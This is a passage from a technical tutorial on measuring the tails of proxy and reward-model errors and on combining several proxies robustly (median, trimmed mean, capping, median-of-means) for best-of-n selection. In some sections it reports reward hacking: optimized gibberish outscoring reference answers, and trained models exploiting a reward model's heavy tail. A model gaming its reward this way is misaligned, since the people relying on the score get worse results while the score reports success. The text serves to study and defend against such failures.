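Dividing by the MAD fails when a judge gives more than half of the answers the same grade, because the MAD is then zero. One then needs a wider range, such as the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Everyday noise also widens a proxy's spread, so dividing by the spread shrinks the part of a noisy proxy's score that reflects the true value. Where trusted ratings exist, it is better to choose the unit so that one extra point of true value raises the score by one point on average.

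Percentile ranks within the pool give every proxy the same distribution and cap every error, but they put the best of 1,000 candidates less than one percentile point ahead of the tenth-best, however far apart the two really are.

### Errors need a trusted reference

Majka and El-Mhamdi note that neither V nor the error U − V is available in real applications, and they call for empirical studies of proxy tails. Such a study needs a substitute for V on a sample of candidates, such as expert ratings, thorough tests for computer code, known answers in mathematics, or a much stronger judge.

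The substitute has errors too, and they enter with the opposite sign, so if an expert badly underrates an answer, the proxy appears to overrate it. Errors shared by the proxy and the substitute are worse because they cancel in the subtraction and go undetected. For this reason, Eisenstein and colleagues supplemented a larger reward model, trained on the same data as their proxies, with a second judge that had not seen those data.

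Raw scores are already available, so their tail is easier to measure than that of the errors. When the true value V and the error X are independent, the heavier of their two tails determines the tail of the raw score U. A light tail in the raw scores therefore implies a light tail in the errors, but a heavy one could come from either the errors or the true values. For example, if errors have a tail index of 3 and true values a tail index of 1.5, both starting at 1, a true value is 1,000 times as likely as an error to exceed 100. The raw scores then have a heavy tail, but selecting the top ones is still a good idea.

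Without independence, the true value V and the error X can both have heavy tails even when the proxy score U has a light one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unusual. However, it can happen with an ordinary proxy. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, and a few answers do so much damage that their true value is −1,000. If the judge misses the damage and awards an 8, the error is 1,008. The grades stay between 1 and 10, but the errors have as heavy an upper tail as the damage does.

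The tail of a proxy's errors is easier to measure when every answer is either right or wrong. All wrong answers have the same true value, so their scores differ only because of the proxy's errors. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above s against s. The curve slopes downward, and its steepness at large s, λ, distinguishes the types of tail. The curve keeps getting steeper for normal errors, becomes a straight line for exponential tails, and flattens out for heavy tails.

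The steepness λ also determines how much a very high score raises the odds that an answer is right. If right answers have a true value of 1 and wrong ones 0, a wrong answer needs an error of s to reach a very high score s, while a right answer needs an error of only s − 1, which is e^λ times as likely. A very high score therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^λ. If 30 per cent of the pool is right and λ is 2, the top-scoring answers are right about 76 per cent of the time. If λ is 0, the figure stays at 30 per cent.

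This calculation assumes that right and wrong answers have the same error distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) drops that assumption and compares the upper tails of the two groups. It shows that a wrong answer can get the top score even when all scores are normally distributed. Suppose right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A wrong answer is then almost 5,000 times as likely as a right one to score above 6. Gui and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations where the noise was largest for poor candidates. In one case that failed, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. Estimating a tail index would not have revealed this problem, since every tail was light. It therefore helps to check whether errors spread more widely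 among poor candidates before measuring anything finer.

### Quantile plots and the Hill estimator

The first step is to draw a quantile plot (or Q–Q plot), which plots the sorted errors against the values that a reference distribution would produce at the same ranks. If the points form a straight line, the errors have the same shape as the reference, apart from location and scale. If the upper end bends upward, the errors have a heavier upper tail than the reference. The reference is usually a normal distribution, but an exponential one is a stricter test because it is the boundary between light and heavy tails.

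One way to check for a power law is to plot the logarithm of each error against the logarithm of n divided by its rank, which gives a straight line with slope 1/a if the errors follow one. In a pool of 1,000 from the running example, the errors at ranks 100, 10 and 1 are typically about 4.6, 22 and 100, so each tenfold decrease in rank multiplies the error by about the same factor. A lognormal distribution gives a line that slowly bends down, but the bend is hard to see in a small sample.

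The Hill estimator, which the statistician Bruce Hill introduced in 1975, puts a number on that slope. Sort the errors so that X₍₁₎ is the largest, and choose how many extremes, m, to use. The estimate of the tail index is

â = 1 / [ (1/m) · Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₘ₊₁₎) ],

with the sum running from i = 1 to m. It works because, in a power law, the logarithm of how many times an error exceeds a threshold follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The formula averages these logarithms and inverts the result.

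Suppose the six largest errors are 60, 27, 20, 16, 13 and 12, and m is 5. Dividing the first five by 12 and taking logarithms gives 1.61, 0.81, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.08. Their average is 0.66, so the estimated index is about 1.5. If the largest error had been 600 instead of 60, the estimate would have been 0.9.

Five extremes are far too few to tell whether the variance is infinite. With m extremes and a tail index of a, the standard error of the estimated 1/a is about 1/(a√m). Infinite variance means that 1/a is at least 0.5. An index of 1.5 gives a 1/a of 0.67, and it takes 64 extremes for that to be two standard errors above 0.5. If these are the top 5 per cent of a random sample, someone has to rate 1,280 candidates.

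A larger m makes the estimate less noisy but includes errors from outside the tail. *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) states the theoretical requirement that m grow with the sample while its share of the sample shrinks to zero, which many choices of m satisfy. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) used the top 10 per cent of 16,384 values and the top 1 per cent of 65,536. Hsu and colleagues used the square root of the sample size, or 32 values out of 1,024, and warned of noisy estimates with fewer than 50 samples. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) chooses m from the data and compares this method with two earlier ones on simulated samples of 10,000, far more than most people can afford to have rated. The common practice is to plot the estimate against m and look for a level stretch.

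The estimator depends on where zero is, a weakness that matters especially for proxies. The table shows its estimates in a very large sample.

| Errors | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (a = 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Running example minus its median | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Running example plus 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Standard normal | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Adding a constant of 10 doesn't change the true tail index, but the estimate from the top 10 per cent of values becomes almost the same as for normal errors. An unremoved Bradley–Terry offset would have this effect. Subtracting the median first distorts the estimate much less. The last row shows that the formula returns a number even when the tail doesn't follow a power law. The normal distribution can be recognised because its estimate keeps rising as fewer extremes are used.

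An alternative that does not depend on the zero is to look only at how far errors exceed a threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ is 1/a for a power law, 0 for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit, so this method can show that a tail is light. However, it is less precise than the Hill estimator. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√m, which is 2.5 times the Hill estimator's for an index of 1.5, so it needs 400 extremes instead of 64 for the same precision.

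This procedure measures one tail at a time. To measure the lower tail, one can flip the signs of the errors and repeat the procedure, as *Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* does for large losses. Pooling the absolute values would mix the indices of the two tails, which can differ. For example, a judge that sometimes fails to read an answer and scores it as worthless has a heavy lower tail and perhaps no heavy upper one.

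### What measurements of real proxies have found

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues were probably the first to look carefully at the tails of reward models, to see whether their theorems about heavy-tailed errors applied. They measured the raw rewards of two open models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, without a trusted reference.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The small model's rewards looked normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier in the exponential quantile plot and a Hill estimate that settled near 0.20 in part of its range. The paper does not specify whether 0.20 is a or 1/a. Only 1/a fits their reading that the result is consistent with a light tail, because if a were 0.20, even the mean would not be finite. If 1/a is 0.20, the index is 5, which is mild and lies between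 the table's values of 3.4 and 7.7 for a standard normal distribution. The exact figure matters little, because the zero of a preference-trained reward is arbitrary.

The chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat then generated 16,000 sequences for a far more realistic test. Starling's rewards for these were roughly normally distributed, and the Hill plot never levelled off. The histogram was skewed to the left, so its lower tail was longer.

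Finally, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-reward inputs with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own text, but the chatbot was almost certain never to write it. A model that produced this input 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (units based on natural logarithms) from the original, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. (The paper prints 0.0257, but the rewards it lists give 0.019.) For the same divergence, one could keep only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of the chatbot's answers. If the reward had a heavy tail that was easy to reach, the search should have done much better. They add that they could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

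The paper's other two experiments use artificial heavy tails. The first simulated best-of-n draws of up to 65,536 candidates, with the true value having twice the standard deviation of the error. In five of six combinations with a lognormal or Student t error, the selected candidate's true value rose at first, then began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 candidates. The second trained a small language model on a reward with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model ended up writing little else, and its reward passed a billion. Both results support the theory, but they are not evidence about the errors of real reward models.

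Later work has made the measurement look less trustworthy. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applied checks fixed in advance to the toxicity scores of texts by four language models. The scores were probabilities from the classifier Detoxify. On 30,000 texts per model, the estimates of ξ lay between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an index of about 1, but three of the four fits failed a goodness-of-fit test. Zhou then replaced each probability p with ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. After this change, all four fits passed at a higher threshold and the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light.

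Zhou calls the first result an artifact of the scale. That is fair as a statement about tail shape, but it doesn't show that raw probabilities are safe to average, because the relevant tail is the one on the scale where the scores are combined. A typical text scored about 0.003. If one of five such classifiers mistakenly gives 0.99 and the others give 0.003, the mean is 0.2.

Two of Zhou's other checks turned up differences that were due to chance. In a pilot with 2,000 texts, and so 100 extremes, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 texts the difference was 0.009. At one of five thresholds, two of the models seemed to have different tails, but the difference disappeared at neighboring thresholds. Zhou calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 extremes per model, and a difference of 0.2 takes 393. Zhou also used a language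 model as a judge, scoring each text by how improbable it was under that model. The estimates of ξ ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, but the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any of the sets of scores.

Conditions can matter more than the model. Hsu and colleagues computed a separate Hill estimate for each of 500 prompts and found that the estimates varied widely. These estimates concern crowding near the top score, not errors, but they suggest that pooling prompts can hide the bad ones. In a test by Gui and colleagues, one reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model was given both the problem and the answer, quality did not clearly decline as the number of candidates grew. When it was given only the answer, quality peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

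### Why ordinary samples miss the extremes

Nearly all of these measurements use ordinary output, while an optimizer selects for unusual output. For best-of-n selection, the only difficulty is sample size. Suppose experts rate 200 random candidates from the running example. The largest error among them will be around 34, and the chance that any exceeds 100 is 18 per cent. Yet errors of that size determine which candidate wins in a pool of 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a flaw confined to the top share δ of scores stays practically invisible until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ. They advise against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the size of the pool that produced it.

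Monteiro Paes and colleagues have a formula that uses only samples from the original model to predict how much reward optimal training can gain. It requires the average of e^(r/λ) to be finite, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reward has a heavy upper tail, that average is infinite, but the average over any sample is finite, so the formula still returns a plausible number.

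Rating the highest-scoring candidates greatly reduces the number of expert ratings needed to estimate the upper tail. The Hill estimator uses only the largest errors, and large overestimates produce high scores. A pool of 6,000 from the running example contains about 67 errors above 20. If the true values vary by only a few points, nearly all of these errors belong to the 100 highest-scoring candidates, so rating those 100 yields about as many extremes as rating all 6,000. Rating the 100 lowest-scoring candidates does the same for the lower tail. One has to repeat this for each proxy, and the method fails when the true values vary as much as the errors do, because many high scores then reflect high true values.

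The same ratings allow a simpler check that doesn't need a tail index. Gui and colleagues compare the average true value of the top-scoring slice with that of the whole pool. If the top 1 per cent is worse than the pool, selection is already doing harm, whatever the shape of the tail. The effect of a given tail index also depends on the size of the pool. In their simulations, errors from a Student t distribution with an index of 6 or less always caused a decline in true value within 512 candidates, but errors with an index of 30, which are still heavy-tailed by definition, caused none.

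Tails are harder to measure under reinforcement learning and adversarial search, which produce outputs that the original model would practically never write. Zhang and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small model to exploit one of them under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's, and at high rewards an independent reward model's score fell. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that nonsense text found by optimization outscored reference answers from GPT-5 on a top-ranked reward model. No sample of ordinary answers, however large, would have contained such text. Measuring the tails of a proxy used as a training target therefore requires rating outputs from the partly trained model and repeating the measurement as training continues.

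## Using the median or trimmed mean with a few proxies

The median and the trimmed mean both withstand a single extreme score. How much they help against heavy-tailed errors depends on how many scores must be extreme at once to make the combined score extreme. For independent errors, we can work this out by simple counting.

### How many proxies have to fail at once

Take k = 2m + 1 proxies whose independent errors each exceed t with probability t^(-a). The median is the score at rank m + 1, so its error exceeds t only if at least m + 1 of the errors do. For large t, the likeliest way for this to happen is that exactly m + 1 do, which gives

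P(median error > t) ≈ C(2m+1, m+1) · t^(−(m+1)a).

Here C(2m+1, m+1) is the number of ways to choose the proxies that fail. It equals 3 for three proxies and 10 for five. Averaging leaves the tail index at a, while taking the median multiplies it by m + 1.

The median of three proxies with an index of 1.5 therefore has an index of 3 and a finite variance, although each proxy's variance is infinite. Cauchy errors have an index of 1, so the median of three has an index of 2, which is just too low for a finite variance. The median of five has an index of 3, so its variance is finite.

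*There is a VaR beyond usual approximations* (Kratz, 2013), a paper on financial and insurance risks, gives the general rule for power-law errors with tail index a. The j-th smallest of n errors has a finite p-th moment exactly when p is less than a(n − j + 1). The median can also help when the errors don't follow a power law. *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables* (2018) cites a 1959 result by P. K. Sen which implies that the median of five errors has a finite mean whenever the cube root of a single error's absolute value does. The same paper shows that if three independent, non-negative errors each have a finite mean, their median has a finite variance, even if their distributions differ.

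When 2m + 1 proxies have different tail indices, the median's index is the sum of the m + 1 smallest, because the proxies with the heaviest tails are the most likely to have large errors together. With indices of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 3, the median's index is 1.2 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.7. If three of the five proxies have normal errors, the median has a light tail however heavy the other two tails are, because it can be far too high only if at least one of the normal errors is also far too high.

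Jureckova (1981), in *Tail-Behavior of Location Estimators*, proved that for symmetric errors, no rule for combining n scores can make the combined error's tails fall more than n times as fast as those of a single error. The theorem covers any rule whose result rises by c when every score rises by c. With five scores, the median makes the tails fall three times as fast, while the limit is five times.

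### The trimmed mean

For the trimmed mean, suppose one drops r scores at each end. The highest score that remains is too high only if r + 1 scores are, so the tail index is (r + 1)a. The approximation assumes that when the trimmed mean is very large, its highest remaining error accounts for nearly all of it. That error must then exceed (k − 2r)t for the average to exceed t:

P(trimmed mean error > t) ≈ C(k, r+1) · ((k − 2r)t)^(−(r+1)a).

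Setting r to 0 gives the earlier formula for the mean, and setting it to m gives the one for the median. The next table applies the formula to the running example, with five proxies and a = 1.5. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores. The winner's error is the error level that, on average, one candidate in the pool exceeds.

| Rule | Tail index | Chance of an error above 10 | Winner's error, 1,000 candidates | Winner's error, 1 million candidates |
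|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.4% | 58 | 5,800 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 0.04% | 7 | 72 |
| Median | 4.5 | 0.03% | 8 | 36 |

The mean would require 1,000 proxies to bring the winner's error down to about 10, and the median gets it slightly lower with five. With the median of five, the winner's error would reach 58 only in a pool of about 9 million candidates.

These are leading-order figures, and they flatter the trimmed mean. Its two other remaining errors add about 2 to the result. Working from the exact densities of the order statistics, which Kratz lists, raises its winner's error to about 9 and its chance of exceeding 10 to about 0.08 per cent. The median involves no other errors, so its figures barely change. It is therefore slightly better than the trimmed mean even in a pool of 1,000, and its lead grows with the pool. (The mean's chance of exceeding 10 is also understated, and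 is closer to 2 per cent.)

True value has more influence on who wins when the winner's error is smaller. With the mean, the winner's error is typically 58, and a five-point lead in V makes a candidate only 14 per cent more likely to reach the same score. With the median, the winner's error is typically 8, and the same lead makes a candidate about 65 times as likely to reach the same score.

### How long the improvement lasts

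The median of finitely many proxies still has a power-law error, so Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues applies to it if the true values have a light tail. Using the median delays the fall in expected true value to the pool's average but doesn't prevent it.

The length of the delay depends on the spread of the true values. The table shows the expected V of the top-scoring one in 1,000 candidates when the true values are normal with mean zero. The figures come from a rough numerical integration.

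| Score used for selection | Standard deviation of V is 1 | Standard deviation of V is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The true value itself | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| Median of five proxies | 0.6 | 15.8 |
| Mean of five proxies | 0.03 | 0.6 |

With the wider spread, replacing the mean with the median makes selection nearly perfect instead of nearly useless. With the narrower spread, the median is better than the mean but still disappointing. Expected V peaks at about 1.3 when one keeps roughly the top 5 per cent, and it is lower when one picks only the best of 1,000.

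The wider pool has the same problem, but at more extreme selection. Expected V is still about 15 for the top one in 18,000, but only about 5 for the top one in 300,000. Testing the median on pools of 1,000 would not reveal this drop.

The outcome can change completely when the true values also have a power-law tail. Suppose V exceeds t with probability t^(-3). The mean's error has a tail index of 1.5, heavier than V's, so errors account for 99.8 per cent of the scores above 100. The median's error has a tail index of 4.5, lighter than V's, so errors account for only about 1 per cent. Above that threshold, selecting more strongly on the median keeps raising the expected true value, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result for true values with a heavier tail than the error.

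The trimmed mean has an index of 3, the same as V. To leading order, errors therefore account for about 27 per cent of very high scores, however large the pool is. Dropping a second score at each end, which gives the median, makes that share shrink towards zero.

For a model trained under a KL penalty, the median offers less protection in theory, because its error is still heavy-tailed enough for Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues to apply. In the running example, the median error has a chance of about 1 in 10^17 of exceeding 10,000. If training raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, the average score would rise by about 13, with a KL divergence of only 0.03. Training might never find outputs that rare, but the penalty would do little to discourage them.

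### The cost when errors are mild

With normal errors, the mean is the most precise of these rules, and the others lose precision by guarding against extreme errors that are rare. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million samples of each size from 2 to 100. For five normal errors with a variance of 1, the median's variance is 0.287, compared with 0.2 for the mean. The median of five proxies is therefore about as precise as the mean of three and a half. The trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores has a variance of about 0.227.

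This reduces the winner's expected true value by less than one would expect from the variances. Suppose true values and individual errors are both normal with a variance of 1, and one picks the best of 1,000 candidates. With the combined errors approximated as normal, the winner's expected true value is about 2.96 with the mean, 2.93 with the trimmed mean and 2.86 with the median, compared with 2.29 for a single proxy. If each error has a variance of 9, the gap between the mean and the median is wider, at 1.94 versus 1.71.

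Park and colleagues also studied the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of the averages of all pairs of scores. Five scores form ten pairs. One extreme score distorts four of the averages, too few to make the median extreme, but two distort seven, which is enough. The tail index is therefore 2a, as for the trimmed mean. The variance with normal errors is only 0.212, close to the mean's, but in the running example the winner's error is about 12, compared with 9 for the trimmed mean.

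Ranking the rules by variance can even give the wrong order for selection. Jureckova (1979), in *Finite-sample comparison of L-estimators of location*, judged rules by how rarely they make extreme errors. For Cauchy errors, every amount of trimming beat the mean. But the mean beat the median for logistic errors and, to her surprise, for double-exponential errors, whose density falls like e^(−|x|) and for which the median is usually the textbook choice.

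With exponential tails, the mean is slightly safer than the median for picking a winner from a large pool, even though it is less precise on ordinary candidates. The mean of five double-exponential errors exceeds t only if their sum exceeds 5t, and the chance of that falls roughly like e^(−5t). The median exceeds t if just three of the errors do, and the chance of that falls like e^(−3t). The median has the smaller variance, 0.35 compared with 0.40, but the error that one candidate in 1,000 exceeds is about 2.4 for the median and 2.2 for the mean.

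### Skewed errors

When errors are skewed, the mean and the median estimate different things. In the running example, a proxy's error averages 3, but half of its errors are below 1.59. The median of five errors averages 1.78. If every candidate's errors have the same distribution, the difference is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.

Using the median or trimmed mean can change the ranking when the shape or scale of the errors varies between candidates. Suppose five judges grade two pieces of code. One piece is sound, has a true value of 8, and gets an 8 from every judge. The other has a hidden flaw that lowers its true value to 7. Each judge has a 20 per cent chance of spotting the flaw, and gives −1 if they spot it and 9 if they miss it. The judges are unbiased, since their expected grade for the flawed piece is 7.

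The mean ranks the flawed piece first only if all five judges miss the flaw, which happens 33 per cent of the time. The trimmed mean also ranks it first when just one judge spots the flaw, because it drops that judge's −1, so it is wrong 74 per cent of the time. The median ranks it first unless at least three judges spot the flaw, so it is wrong 94 per cent of the time. Adding judges makes the mean more reliable but the median almost certain to be wrong.

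Robust rules such as the median discard a lone outlying score whether it is an error or the only score that reflects something important. Before using the median, it helps to have someone inspect a sample of candidates on which one proxy disagrees sharply with the rest. If the outlying proxy is usually right, the other proxies are failing to measure something, and the choice of aggregator won't fix that.

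The difference between the mean and the median can also favor the median when some candidates are harder to judge than others. Suppose the errors for these candidates follow the running example's distribution multiplied by two. The mean of five proxies then overrates them by an average of 3 points relative to the others, and the median overrates them by 1.8.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted scores that can move an aggregator's result arbitrarily far. With five scores, it is 1/5 for the mean, 2/5 for the trimmed mean that drops one score at each end, and 3/5 for the median. Park and colleagues use another common definition, the largest share of corrupted scores that an aggregator can withstand, which gives 0, 1/5 and 2/5. Textbooks often give 1/2 for the median, which is the limit for large samples under either definition.

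For independent power-law errors, the breakdown point also determines the tail index. If it takes b corrupted scores to break one of these rules, the rule's tail index is b · a. The breakdown point requires no assumptions about probabilities, so it also applies when a proxy crashes, has its scale reversed or is attacked.

The median works best with an odd number of proxies. With four proxies, the usual median is the average of the middle two scores, so two corrupted scores are enough to break it, just as with three proxies.

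| Number of proxies | Corrupted scores that break the median | Tail index when a = 1.5 | Winner's error, 1,000 candidates | Variance with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 0.449 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 8 | 0.287 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.211 |

The variances come from simulations by Park and colleagues, and the winner's errors are leading-order approximations. With normal errors, going from three proxies to four makes the median much more precise, but it doesn't change the median's tail index. Going from four to five raises the tail index but improves precision only slightly. In the running example, switching from the mean to the median of five proxies reduces the winner's error much more than then going from five proxies to seven. All these gains require the extreme errors to be independent.

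### How much to trim

More trimming gives more protection against extremes, but *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (Oliveira and Resende, 2023) notes that it also introduces some bias. General advice on how much to trim mostly concerns larger samples. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) recounts that the statistician Stephen Stigler compared robust estimators on real datasets in 1977 and found that trimming 10 per cent at each end was often among the best choices. A later analysis only partly agreed. With five proxies, 10 per cent is half a score, so rounding down means no trimming.

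Oliveira and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is as accurate as any estimator can be, up to a constant factor, even with infinite variance and some corrupted data. Their rule drops the same number of scores from each end: the number that may be corrupted, plus ln(4/α) rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of failure. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the logarithm term alone removes 9 scores from each end, so the rule needs at least 19 scores and cannot guide a choice among five.

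With so few scores, it is easier to choose r directly from the tail index a. Kratz drops the largest terms of a sum and shows that the rest have finite p-th moments if the number dropped exceeds p/a − 1. For a = 1.5, dropping one term is enough for a finite variance. Kratz prefers a finite fourth moment, which requires dropping two, because the remaining sum can still be far from normal when only its variance is known to be finite. Dropping two scores at each end of a panel of five leaves only the median.

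Using the combined score for selection adds another criterion for choosing r. If the true values have a power-law tail, (r + 1)a should exceed that tail's index. Otherwise, errors will continue to determine at least a fixed share of the extreme cases. If the true values have a light tail, no r is large enough for every pool size, so one has to compare the winner's error with the spread of the true values at the pool size being used.

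When only the upper tail is heavy, as in the running example, one can drop the two highest scores and average the other three. The tail index is 4.5, the same as for the median, but the winner's error falls to about 4 because the largest remaining error counts for only a third of the average. However, a single extreme underestimate can now rule out a good candidate, as it can with the minimum. Dropping only high scores therefore requires separate evidence that the lower tail is light, since the upper tail's index doesn't measure this.

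### Capping each score before averaging

The main alternative to trimming is capping, which replaces every score above a set limit with that limit and then takes the ordinary mean. If extreme underestimates are a risk, one sets a lower limit as well. No single proxy can then move the mean far, and every proxy still contributes to it.

In the running example, suppose the true values are close to zero and the cap is 10. About 15 per cent of candidates have at least one capped score, but each one adds only about 1.6 to the mean. The winner's error is roughly 6, compared with 8 under the median. A typical candidate's error is higher under capping (about 2.4, compared with 1.8), so the winner's error is also closer to that of a typical candidate. When errors are mild and rarely reach the cap, capping keeps nearly all of the mean's precision. It also bounds the score, which removes the low-KL loophole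 that the median leaves open.

These advantages depend on knowing where good scores end and errors begin. With a cap of 10, candidates with true values of 12 and 20 will usually both score 10 on all five proxies. The median and the trimmed mean have no such limit, since a true value of 1,000 raises all five scores. Kwa and colleagues give a stock-trading example with the same drawback. However, they consider clipping acceptable in Atari games, where researchers commonly clip rewards to between −1 and 1, because the reward there is not the true goal anyway.

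A cap can instead depend on the candidate's own scores. Winsorizing replaces the highest score with the second-highest and the lowest with the second-lowest, then averages all five. Oliveira and Resende note that truncating at sample quantiles is properly called a Winsorized mean. The tail index is the same as for trimming one score at each end, since two very high scores are still enough to make the average very high. But the second-highest score now counts twice, so it has 40 per cent of the weight instead of a third. In the running example, the winner's error is therefore about 10, slightly more than with trimming. According to Oliveira and colleagues, experiments from 1974 also suggested that trimming is usually better.

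Another option is to pull every score more than c from the median back to a distance of c, and then average. Candidate A from the first section has scores of 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4 and 48. With c = 2, the 48 becomes 5.1 and the average is 3.42, still well below candidate B's 5.1. Only two of five scores can lie above the median, so the result exceeds the median by at most 2c/5. The result therefore has the same tail index as the median, 4.5, and the rule still preserves a true value of 1,000. If c is two or three times the ordinary noise, the rule also keeps most of the mean's precision when errors are normal. It closely resembles an estimator that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964.

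This rule needs an estimate of the ordinary noise, which one can get from the spread of the proxies around their median across many candidates. Setting c too high brings back some of the mean's sensitivity to extreme scores, though an extreme score can never add more than c/5. Setting c too low just gives the median.

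## Using median-of-means and other medians over many readings

With five scores per candidate, there are few options between the mean and the median. Some settings provide far more scores. An AI judge whose grades vary between runs can grade the same answer 100 times, and a survey can collect hundreds of people's ratings of one item. In both cases, every number is a reading of the same candidate. Reinforcement learning also produces many numbers at once, but they are one proxy's scores for different outputs, and a median over them has a different purpose.

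### The algorithm and its guarantee

Suppose a judge grades one answer N times, and the readings are independent with mean μ and variance σ². The aim is to estimate μ, the judge's long-run average for that answer. Median-of-means splits the readings at random into b blocks of m = N/b readings, averages each block and takes the median of the b averages.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove the median-of-means guarantee by bounding the error of one block's average and then counting blocks. The average of a block's m readings has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, a quantity lies more than s standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/s². With s = 2, a block average differs from μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4.

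The median of the averages can miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks do. No more than a quarter of them are expected to, and the blocks are independent, so this becomes very unlikely as b grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such counts, limits the probability to e^(−2b(1/2 − 1/4)²), which gives

P(|estimate − μ| > 2σ/√m) ≤ e^(−b/8).

For a failure probability of δ, one therefore needs b = 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, rounded up. Substituting m = N/b turns the error bound into

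σ · √(32 ln(1/δ) / N).

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the plain mean's error by σ/√(δN). With δ = 0.001, this is 31.6σ/√N, while median-of-means needs 56 blocks and has an error of at most about 15σ/√N. The mean would need 4.5 times as many readings for the same guarantee. With δ = 0.000001, the bound is 1,000σ/√N for the mean and 21σ/√N for median-of-means. The mean has the better guarantee when δ is above about 0.006. With δ = 0.05, for example, its bound is 4.5σ/√N, compared with 9.8σ/√N for median-of-means. Lugosi and Mendelson note that some distributions nearly attain the mean's bound, so a better proof could not lower it much for all distributions.

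Very small failure probabilities matter for selection because rare failures have many chances to occur in a large pool. For there to be less than a 1 per cent chance that any of 1,000 candidates is far off, δ has to be 0.00001 for each one. The factor is then 19 for median-of-means and 316 for the mean.

Hoeffding's inequality also somewhat overstates the number of blocks needed. Calculating the binomial probabilities exactly shows that 33 blocks are enough for δ = 0.001, which lowers the factor from 15 to 11.5.

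No rule can guarantee a much smaller error than median-of-means for every distribution. Lugosi and Mendelson compare two sources of readings that nearly always return 0, but one occasionally returns a large number c and the other −c, so their means differ. If the large values are rare enough, N readings often contain only zeros, and nobody can tell which source produced them. So for any estimator, there is some distribution on which its error exceeds σ · √(ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at least δ. The bound for median-of-means is at most 5.7 times this limit.

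### When the variance is infinite

The proof above fails for the running example's errors, because σ is infinite. Lugosi and Mendelson give a weaker result that needs only a finite moment of order 1 + α, for some α between 0 and 1. If M is the average of |X − μ|^(1+α), then with 8 ln(2/δ) blocks the error is at most

8 · (12 · M^(1/α) · ln(1/δ) / N)^(α/(1+α))

with probability at least 1 − δ. No estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

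A power law with tail index a has finite moments of every order below a, so the exponent α/(1+α) can be arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/a. For an index of 1.5, that limit is 1/3, so halving the error takes about eight times as many readings with median-of-means, as it does with the mean. The advantage of median-of-means is again in the rare failures. Lowering δ from one in 1,000 to one in a million multiplies the mean's error by 100, to leading order, but multiplies the bound for median-of-means by only 1.26.

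### Why not take the plain median?

The plain median of all N readings is simpler and even less sensitive to extremes, but it does not estimate μ when the readings are skewed. Averages of large enough blocks are less skewed, so their median is closer to μ.

In this example, a single judge grades each of the two pieces of code from the preceding section 100 times. The sound piece always gets an 8, while the flawed one gets −1 in 20 per cent of readings and 9 in the rest. The table shows how often each rule ranks the flawed piece lower, and how each rule performs on the running example's errors when they occur as fresh noise in every reading. The figures for the running example are leading-order approximations, except the median's, which comes from a normal approximation.

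| Rule for 100 readings | Noise that one candidate in 1,000 exceeds | Flawed code ranked below sound code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.5 | 99% of the time |
| Median-of-means, 5 blocks of 20 | 6 | 94% of the time |
| Plain median | 2.0 | almost never |

The plain median is best if the noise has the same distribution for every candidate. Median-of-means is safer if the noise may be skewed for some candidates but not others, as when rare low readings are the only sign of a real defect.

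### Trimmed means and Catoni's estimator

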